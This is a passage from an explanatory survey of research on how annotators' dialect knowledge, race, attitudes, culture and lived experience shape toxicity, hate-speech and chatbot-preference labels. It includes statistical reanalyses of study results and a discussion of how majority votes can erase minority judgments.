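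A classifier can learn this pattern without any information about dialect. If annotators usually label tweets with a certain expression "offensive", the classifier raises its score for any text containing it. Perspective, for instance, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as a harmless way to say the same thing.

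Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that crowdworkers had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. For the classifier trained on the larger dataset, the corresponding figures for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. That classifier also labelled as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

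The classifier often flagged tweets in African American English that the crowdworkers had accepted. If the workers were also too harsh, the true share of harmless tweets it flagged was higher than the share measured against their labels.

The usual measure of success hid the problem. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of African American English tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it looked better on the dialect it treated worse. A short calculation explains this. Let h be the share of African American English tweets that workers did not call offensive. Mistakes on those tweets alone make up 0.463 × h of the total, and all mistakes together came to 5.7%. So

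h ≤ 0.057 / 0.463 ≈ 0.12

Workers had therefore labelled at least 88% of these tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. The dataset's makers had searched for words from Hatebase, the list of hate terms, so the sample did not represent everyday use of the dialect.

On a broader collection of tweets, the same classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues repeated the test on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, and the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The gap is probably smaller here because many African Americans don't use the dialect in every tweet, or at all. Interpreting these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

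In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern in five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by users whose language was mostly African American-aligned or mostly white-aligned. The table shows the percentage of tweets each classifier flagged under one of its labels.

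| Who labelled the training data | Label | African American-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with an outside check | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers (24,783 tweets) | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers (91,951 tweets) | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

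The gap appears no matter who labelled the tweets, even when the annotators were activists chosen for their knowledge of discrimination. The only label the classifier gave more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the first dataset, at 0.3% compared with 0.1% for African American-aligned tweets. But a single user wrote nearly all the racist tweets in that dataset, so the classifier can't have learned much about racism in general.

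Vocabulary accounts for part of the gap. One reclaimed slur appeared in about 2.25% of African American-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained this word, and then using only tweets that contained a common sexist insult. In most cases the differences shrank but did not disappear.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even a classifier trained on perfect labels may learn a false link between the dialect and abuse, and amplify it. The classifiers in these tests were small and are now dated. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites the two 2019 studies as evidence on dialect, but they can't show how large the gap is in current systems.

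### Telling annotators about the dialect

To test whether missing context had influenced the labels, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two crowdsourced datasets. Three separate groups of workers labelled the tweets. The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect group also saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The third group was told to consider the author's likely race directly. For each tweet, five workers in each group said whether it was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

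The table gives the percentage of answers about African American English tweets.

| What annotators considered | Could offend anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to me: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 25.1 | 32.3 | 26.9 |
| Dialect | 33.1 | 22.7 | 44.1 | 23.2 |
| Likely race | 30.1 | 28.4 | 41.4 | 18.0 |

Thinking about the author's likely race lowered the share of "yes" answers by 12 percentage points when workers were asked whether the text could offend anyone. Both kinds of information had a statistically significant effect on answers to that question, but only the information about race significantly affected whether workers said they were offended themselves.

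The tweets were identical, so the information must have caused the change. The new labels may have been more accurate, but the experiment did not compare them with the judgments of people who speak the dialect. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of methods, adds that this kind of prompt can sometimes strengthen annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

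### Attitudes and stereotypes

Annotators' beliefs can matter more than their race. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English and five that contained swearing. The workers then answered questions about their attitudes, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

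Workers with stronger racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more offensive (0.45). The difference by race was smaller. Black workers rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white workers 3.59.

The results were much weaker for African American English. Workers' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, and did not correlate significantly with rating them as offensive. Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, many containing slurs or swearing. Two Black workers, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. Conservatives rated the African American English posts as slightly more offensive and more racist, but Sap and colleagues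 again found no effect of the annotator's race.

This complicates the idea of reducing dialect bias by hiring more Black annotators. Some Black Americans don't speak African American English, and some who do may disapprove of its use in writing. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect or understand that its words aren't inherently toxic. The first study used only five posts in the dialect, though, and all were mild, so it could have missed differences that stronger language would reveal.

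Stereotypes about a group can also affect whether annotators notice hate against it. In a study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, 857 people who passed the study's checks rated a typical member of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. They then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. People applied about 3% more hate labels to the posts about a group for every extra point they gave it for intelligence on an eight-point scale. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the difference is about 23% (1.03⁷ ≈ 1.23). Ratings of a group's warmth made no significant difference.

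A group that many annotators look down on may therefore get less protection from the finished classifier. But the effect per point is small, and the researchers deliberately chose posts on which expert annotators disagreed. Stereotypes probably matter less when a post is plainly hateful.

### Annotators from the targeted groups

If outsiders overlook some insults, people from the targeted group may be better at labelling them. Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, tested this with three pools of American annotators: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third came from a sample about African Americans, a third from a sample about LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither group. Five people from each pool rated each comment, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

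On average, the pools hardly differed in how they labelled toxicity. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, a difference that was not significant. The gap was wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label a comment an insult.

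Averages conceal disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences ran in both directions:

- One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and nobody in the control pool did.
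- Another wrote sarcastically that a man who had shot two police officers would count as mentally ill rather than as a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did.
- Four of five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic. No LGBTQ rater did.

About 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity group, compared with 49% of the comments where the pools' averages were equal. Some of the disagreements could be due to chance, because each average is based on only five ratings.

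Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rate a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test hate speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's classifier scored 0.79, the control pool's 0.75 and the African American pool's 0.71. The order was reversed on ordinary news comments, where the LGBTQ pool's classifier scored 0.87, the control pool's 0.90 and the African American pool's 0.91. The African American pool's classifier was also worse than the control pool's at recognising harmless sentences that contained "gay" or "queer".

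One targeted group's judgment can't simply substitute for another's. A classifier's scores also depend on who labelled the test sets. If those annotators misjudged comments about a group, a classifier that labelled the comments correctly would score lower.

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki reanalysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from the Berkeley data. White annotators and annotators of colour mostly responded to the same language, with a small but statistically reliable difference in which wording raised their ratings. White annotators seemed more sensitive to openly violent words, and annotators of colour to language that depends on context. But this pattern changed when the researchers used another model of word meanings, so the study gives good evidence only that a difference exists.

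### Lived experience as expertise

Outsiders need local knowledge to read posts from some communities correctly. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, studied 1,851 tweets with images, posted by 173 people connected to gang-involved young people in Chicago. They wanted to build a system that detects aggression and grief so that violence prevention workers could step in early.

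Two pairs of annotators labelled every tweet. A local violence prevention organisation helped to find the first pair, two African American Chicagoans who knew the area's language and gangs. The second pair were graduate students in social work, one African American and one white. The students learned about local gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users and practised on 100 posts with feedback from an experienced annotator.

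The local experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, while the students labelled 2.9% and 4.8%. When the pairs disagreed about aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not in about 95% of cases. The pairs mostly agreed about grief and drug use.

Interviews with the experts explained some of the differences. They knew that pointing a gang's hand sign upwards shows allegiance and pointing it downwards shows disrespect. They recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison, and a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the tweets, but neither student was significantly more likely to see aggression when they were present. Hiring more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

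Here the insiders found more aggression than the outsiders did, but in the African American English experiment extra context made annotators more lenient, so local knowledge can shift labels in either direction.

The gap may have causes besides knowledge. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled cautiously because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have wanted to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The experts also worked quickly and admitted to some mistakes. Two experts and two students are too few to show how typical the differences are, but the study does show that outsiders can miss relevant information even after careful preparation.

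### Whether training removes the differences

Some of these disagreements may come from vague instructions, and a clear definition and proper training might reduce them. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, two sentences of context about dialect or race changed many labels. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work that calls for better training because experts and crowdworkers show similar biases.

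The available evidence suggests that instructions help only partly. Everyone in the stereotype study had read the same definition of hate speech and passed a test on it, yet their labels still varied with their view of each group. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, describe an experiment in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions only partly towards it. Their agreement was 0.29 on the standard scale, where 1 is perfect. Even professional moderators scored only 0.46 on a similar scale.

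The makers of the 24,783-tweet dataset told crowdworkers to consider the whole tweet and its context, and not to judge it by any particular word, however offensive. The classifier trained on those labels still had the widest gap of the five that Davidson and colleagues tested. Some of that gap may have arisen after the labelling, because the classifier took only words and short phrases as input.

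Training is also limited to what the trainers know. Patton and colleagues had to learn from the local experts which hand gestures were threatening before they could teach this to students. When people honestly disagree about what is offensive, training them to agree means choosing one side's standard. That may be right for a tool that enforces a specific law, such as the Dutch one, but the people who write the instructions then decide whose standard applies.

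### The people who rate chatbot answers

After a chatbot's language model has learned from its pretraining corpus, developers often show annotators several answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. These annotators therefore help decide how the chatbot talks about subjects such as religion, politics or grief.

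Developers rarely publish who their annotators are. To study how annotators affect the labels, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries, the researchers divided places in the study among world regions so that Europeans would not fill them all. Everyone had to speak English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

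People in different places preferred different models. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is noise, since the rankings also shifted a good deal between random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole population was at least as good as when a representative 100 chose, but people who weren't white were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice this. Americans preferred even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

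These differences can show up only if annotators are given different answers to choose from. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country by age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among answers the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. For a user struggling with a loss, for instance, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every country.

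The researchers asked 21 language models the same questions. Their English answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model gave four answers to a question, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. An annotator choosing among four secular answers can't express a preference for a religious one, so recruiting more religious annotators would achieve little. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

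Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The answers shown in their survey were designed to bring out differences in values, so the survey probably exaggerates how much people disagree about everyday chatbot answers.

Newer projects have recruited more people but not always from more places. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 Prolific participants, all in Britain and the United States, compared 28 models, with quotas for age, ethnicity and political views. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to test whether selecting raters by lottery to match the population would change a model's behaviour. It notes that public preference datasets rarely include enough information about raters to try this.

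Annotators' backgrounds don't always make a visible difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions, giving about 23,000 answers. Raters in every recorded demographic group favoured actions that expressed a given trait at similar rates. As in the study by Goyal and colleagues, similar averages could still hide disagreement about particular scenarios.

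Some apparent differences may not reflect stable opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing inconsistent annotators is also a choice about whom to include. If people who work in a second language answer less consistently, for example, this filtering would exclude many of them.

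## Measuring how much labels depend on annotators' backgrounds

Most of the studies above compared two or three groups of annotators, usually within one country. A broader approach is to have people from many countries relabel part of an existing dataset and see whose answers are closest to the original labels. Santy and colleagues did this in *NLPositionality*.

### Relabelling old data with volunteers

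They tested two datasets. Social Chemistry contains short descriptions of behaviour, such as "telling a woman what to do", with labels for how acceptable people find it. Dynahate contains posts labelled as hateful or not. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers picked 300 items from each dataset, favouring items likely to divide opinion.
2. They put the items on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Volunteers stated their country, age, gender, education and other details. They received no pay, but could see how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them.
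3. For each item, the researchers averaged the answers within each group. On average, for example, men considered it acceptable to tell a woman what to do, and women considered it bad.
4. They calculated the correlation (r) between each group's averages and the original labels. A high value means that the group and the dataset rank the items in much the same way.

For Social Chemistry, 612 volunteers gave 11,294 answers. The correlation between their answers and the dataset's labels was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those who had lived longest in the group of African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 for those who had lived longest in Latin America. For Dynahate, the correlations for the same groups were 0.70, 0.39 and 0.39. Santy and colleagues concluded that the datasets align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

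### How few answers lower a group's score

People from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 of the Social Chemistry answers, about 28 per item, while Latin Americans gave 281, fewer than one per item. A single answer depends much more on who happened to give it than an average of 28 does. This randomness lowers a small group's correlation with the dataset, even if the group agrees with the dataset as much as any other.

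The Spearman–Brown formula makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Let ρ be the reliability of one annotator, meaning how strongly the answers of two random members of a group correlate across items. The reliability of an average of n answers is then

Rₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset in which 13 people had rated how similar pairs of words are. The reliability was 0.59 for one person and 0.95 for the average of all 13, as the formula predicts. They also had new workers rate the same pairs twice, and the formula again closely matched the results.

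Even a perfect set of scores can't correlate perfectly with a noisy average. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the average's reliability, as *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on computer models of meaning, points out. So

observed r = true r × √Rₙ

Suppose every group has a true correlation of 0.78 with Social Chemistry and one annotator's reliability is 0.4. With 28 answers per item, Rₙ is 0.95, its square root is 0.97, and the observed correlation is about 0.76. With one answer per item, Rₙ is 0.4, its square root is 0.63, and the observed correlation is about 0.49. The observed correlations of two groups with identical views would then differ by 0.27 only because one group gave more answers per item.

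The table shows this calculation for all nine regions. The "expected" column shows what each region would score if its true correlation were 0.78 and only the number of answers differed.

| Region where volunteers had lived longest | Answers | Expected r | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Confucian (East Asian) | 528 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
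| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Only Latin America scored below the expected value, so noise could produce most of the apparent gap between English-speaking countries and the rest. The expected values are rough, partly because volunteers did not spread their answers evenly. The items that a small group covered had slightly more answers than the average suggests, which would raise the group's expected score by a few hundredths. The expected values also assume a reliability of 0.4. Agreement within the regions ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, and lower agreement would reduce the expected score.

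Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Baltic group would then have had one of the lowest scores. It scored 0.73, and the Confucian group scored almost as high as English speakers. These groups may really be closer to the dataset than others. But volunteers gave about 18 answers each on average, so the Baltic result comes from roughly eight people, who may not be typical of the region.

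Comparisons between larger groups are more informative than the regional ranking. Native English speakers gave 7,338 answers and scored 0.76, while everyone else gave 2,157 and scored 0.62. Under the same assumptions, noise would lower the second score only to 0.71. The remaining difference of about 0.09 is evidence that Social Chemistry fits some people's judgments less well.

The finding about age is weaker. People aged 20 to 30 scored 0.74 and those aged 30 to 40 scored 0.66. But the older group gave far fewer answers, and noise alone would produce scores of 0.74 and 0.63. Social Chemistry's original annotators were mostly in their thirties, so there was no obvious reason for the dataset to favour people in their twenties.

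### How much of the difference between annotators a group explains

Researchers use multilevel models to measure how much annotators' backgrounds influence their answers, because correlations with old labels only measure whose views a dataset resembles. These models separate several sources of variation. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) applied them to eight datasets in which people had judged whether text, images or chatbot answers were harmful. These were the only such datasets they found that recorded both where annotators came from and other details such as age and gender.

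Their basic model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + annotator's strictness + item's severity + remaining error

Some annotators call many things harmful and others call few. This spread in strictness is the between-rater variance. The researchers then added each annotator's group to their analysis. If this reduces the unexplained variance by 5%, the group accounts for 5% of the differences in strictness between annotators.

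One version of the model added the annotator's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Another added the annotator's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey. Each addition significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets. Demographics reduced between-rater variance by 5.25% on average and cultural zone by 5.08%. The reduction from cultural zone ranged from 0.4% to 18.4% across datasets. Cultural zone also improved predictions in six datasets when the model already included demographics, so it explains some differences between annotators that demographics do not.

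Suppose the difference between two equally large groups explains 5% of the variance in strictness. If strictness follows a bell curve within each group, a random annotator from the stricter group will be stricter than a random annotator from the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. The effect is real, but most of the variation in strictness has other causes.

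One of the eight datasets was the hate speech data from *NLPositionality*. Neither demographics nor cultural zone had a significant effect in it. But 97% of the volunteers belonged to a single cultural zone, so the data can't show that culture is irrelevant or support a detailed ranking of cultures.

### Predicting one person's answers

Using a group's average to predict what an individual member will say is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. White annotators may on average be more likely to call African American English toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is. In the example above, someone who always assumed that the member of the stricter group was the stricter person would be wrong 37% of the time.

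Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group information helps a program predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 American annotators and compared three versions of the program:

- The first had a separate component for each annotator, which learned from that person's own labels.
- The second also had components for groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34.
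- The third had the same group components, but the researchers assigned annotators to the groups at random. This showed whether any improvement came from the group information or simply from a larger program.

The group information made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women's labels, for example, the three versions scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 out of 100.

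This result is limited because the program had already seen about 20 labels by each person, which are a better guide to that person's habits than their age or gender. The experiment tested whether group membership adds any information to those labels, not whether groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that they examined one trait at a time, and that group information might matter more for posts about those groups.

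Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a different conclusion from the same source of toxicity labels. Their program used a combination of eight traits for each annotator, including education, political views and the importance of religion. It predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 64.5, compared with 54.3 for a program with a separate component for each annotator. They argue that 20 labels per person are too few to train such components, so the 2023 design could not have shown a benefit.

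However, the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. With two other ways of turning text into numbers, a simple program with no information about annotators scored 59.3 and 61.3 on toxicity, against 62.9 and 64.5 for the new method. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the advantage shrank to about one point. Most annotators in the test data had also labelled items in the training data. Because a combination of eight traits can come close to identifying one person, the new method may have learned some individuals' habits rather than anything about their groups.

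*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. The researchers gave language models a profile of each annotator and asked them to predict whether that person would find a text offensive. They then checked the predictions for each person, for the average of each group, and for the average of everyone who had labelled the text.

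Profiles hardly improved predictions of individual annotators' labels. The F1 score rose from 41.0 to 42.6 for existing models used without further training, and fell slightly for models trained on the task. Profiles helped more clearly with predicting averages over all annotators. For the models without further training, the correlation between predicted and real averages rose from 0.43 to 0.54 when profiles were included.

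The reason is that individual quirks cancel out in an average, while a difference shared by a whole group remains. Wang and colleagues divide a person's answer into three parts:

answer = general view of the text + shift linked to the person's background + individual remainder

Averaging the labels of n people from one group reduces the variance of the remainder from σ² to σ²/n but leaves the shift unchanged. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a comment offensive. Knowing a person's group lets a program guess their label correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%, which is a barely noticeable improvement. But if 400 people from each group label the comment, the groups' averages will differ by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the difference is easy to detect.

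In the three datasets studied, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in answers to the same item. Two annotators from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups. Developers will therefore learn little about what a particular user finds offensive from that user's demographics. To find out whether a group as a whole objects to a text, they need to ask enough of its members.

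### Small average effects and large effects on particular items

Annotators' group membership can explain only a few per cent of the variation in labels on average across a dataset, but much more on some items. For example, two equally large groups might label 100 comments and answer alike on 90 of them. On each of the other ten, 80% of one group and 20% of the other see an attack. Group membership then explains 36% of the variation on each of those ten comments and none on the rest, an average of 3.6% across the dataset. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the groups were interchangeable.

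The differences can also cancel out on average. If the first group is stricter on five of the ten comments and the second group is stricter on the other five, the groups are equally strict overall, and the multilevel models above would show no effect of group membership on strictness. Goyal and colleagues' comparison of African American, LGBTQ and other annotators showed this pattern, with similar averages but strong disagreement about particular comments.

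*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) presents a way to detect such cases by measuring polarisation, which is high when the ratings of a comment form separate clusters, for example many ones and fives but few threes. If women's ratings cluster around one value and men's around another, the ratings are polarised overall but not within either group, and gender accounts for the split. Pooling the ratings of several comments can hide this. If women find only the first comment toxic and men only the second, each group's pooled ratings will look as divided as everyone's.

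Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore compare the groups within each comment before combining the results. In four datasets, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation. Differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as very religious and non-religious annotators. But in the two datasets where most comments had only five or six annotators, some of the polarisation did not match any possible grouping of those annotators. The researchers suspect that the few people who labelled a comment sometimes included nobody from the relevant group.

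By one estimate, up to 20 annotators per comment are enough for reliable results, but many datasets have three to five. If a group makes up 10% of the available annotators, the chance that none of its members labels a given comment is 59% with five annotators and 12% with 20.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for the features of a text that divide annotators. They combined annotators' traits with more than 300 text features, such as the number of slurs or long words, in four English datasets on hateful, toxic or offensive language. Their statistical method pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so only fairly clear effects remain.

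In two of the datasets, no background trait had a clear effect by itself. Most of the remaining effects came from the wording, and several came from combinations of wording and traits. Older annotators found comments more offensive when they contained more hateful words, but the number of such words made less difference to younger annotators. The effect of age also depended on politics. Among strong conservatives, older people gave lower ratings than younger people, while among strong liberals they gave higher ones. An analysis of age alone would have averaged these opposite effects.

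Attitudes sometimes mattered more than demographics. In a third dataset, the only trait with a consistent effect by itself was how important annotators considered protecting others from harm. In the fourth, the two traits with a consistent effect were whether annotators were fine with seeing the post they were labelling and whether they thought it should be removed. These two results explain little, because both questions are close to asking whether the post is toxic.

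The patterns did not carry over well from one dataset to another. Even when Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. One apparent effect of being Hindu arose because items with slang and misspellings happened to have more Hindu annotators. A team can't safely assume that a group of annotators will react to the team's texts as an earlier study reported.

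Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many items a culturally narrow group of annotators would miss. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority of exactly one group would probably consider it harmful. One example was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight annotators from secular countries that value self-expression found it offensive, but all five from traditional countries that value self-expression did.

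In most of the datasets, about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, but some of that share could be due to chance. The method accepts groups as small as three annotators. With two groups of that size, it counts an item as sensitive if two people in one group object and nobody in the other does. If a third of people from each background would object to every item, the random selection of annotators would still make nearly one item in five look sensitive. Most items had more annotators than that, so the effect of chance should be smaller. Under a stricter threshold, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%.

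These findings suggest spending more of the labelling budget on controversial items. For example, Maurer and colleagues recommend that many women of different backgrounds label items containing slurs against women, while uncontroversial items need fewer annotators. But it is hard to know in advance which items are controversial. Saakyan and colleagues trained language models to pick out culturally sensitive items from a set in which half were sensitive and half were unanimously judged safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every item.

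The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the annotators by predicting each cultural group's verdict. On the dataset that covered all four groups, none of the models reliably did better than a program that labelled everything unsafe. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

### Asking about experience during the task

Few datasets record annotators' backgrounds, and those that do usually rely on a form that people fill in once. A form can record that someone is an immigrant, but not whether this influenced their view of a particular post. Two 2026 studies made this question part of the labelling task. These studies directed attention to the annotators themselves, unlike the experiment that told annotators about a tweet's dialect.

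In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a skincare product. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. After rating each advertisement, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, marked which parts of their identity had influenced them, and explained why.

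Different parts of a person's identity mattered for different texts. One Black woman referred to her gender when she judged the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when she judged the skincare one. A demographic form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity, but not which one she referred to in each case. Another participant first rated the job advertisement as very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent non-native speakers.

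The extra information was not always accurate. One woman criticised the skincare advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but marked gender as the relevant part of her identity. Some workers found it painful to revisit their experiences, and others wrote as little as possible. The task took 32 minutes on average, so at £9 an hour each person's judgments of two texts cost about £4.80. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the reflection changed the ratings.

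Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, included a comparison group. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, about half of whom had direct experience of the subject they would judge, which was immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Each person labelled ten posts on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". The posts contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinions, but the researchers wrote them so that a person from the targeted group might read them differently.

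Before labelling, 60 participants read about a related dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject and turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled first and answered questions about their background afterwards.

| | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
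|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| "Clearly harmful" labels | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Relevance of own identity or experience (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Spread of harm labels (0 to 2.32) | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.11 | 0.07 |

People who had the conversation saw more harm and agreed less with one another, whereas annotator training normally aims to increase agreement. On posts about gender, the average rating barely changed, but the ratings spread out because some people moved towards "harmful" and others away from it.

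The researchers also read the explanations that 24 of the participants had written for their labels. Those who had the conversation drew on their own experience, group membership or knowledge of how people talk about the subject in 51% of explanations, compared with 21% in the other group. References to personal background increased most among people the researchers had not recruited for their experience. Some of them judged posts about gender by drawing on their class or the region where they grew up, which the recruitment questions had not covered.

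The experiment was small, and the differences in harm ratings and relevance only just reached statistical significance when the researchers compared people rather than individual labels. Participants may have guessed that the study was about hidden harm and looked for it. Munir and colleagues argue that this would have made people agree more, but a general rise in ratings can also spread labels more evenly across the scale. The chatbot's summary may also have influenced how participants saw their own experience.

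The conversation lengthened the typical session from 44 to 51 minutes. Each worker has to complete it only once, so the added time per label would fall if the same person went on to label hundreds of posts. Munir and colleagues regard the extra disagreement as a success because they want a dataset to show how different readers understand a post. A dataset can show this only if it keeps each person's answer instead of combining them all into one label.

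## Label categories and majority votes: how minority judgments disappear

Most datasets keep a single answer for each item. An annotator's judgment counts towards that answer only if the available labels can express the judgment and the annotator passes the project's quality checks. Even then, other annotators can outvote them.

### What the labels allow people to say

Suppose annotators must say whether a post is offensive, yes or no. Someone who thinks it is fine between friends but rude from a stranger has no way to record this. If the instructions add "when in doubt, answer no", annotators who suspect the post is offensive but aren't sure will be counted as finding it inoffensive. An "unsure" option would record their doubt, provided researchers don't discard those answers later.

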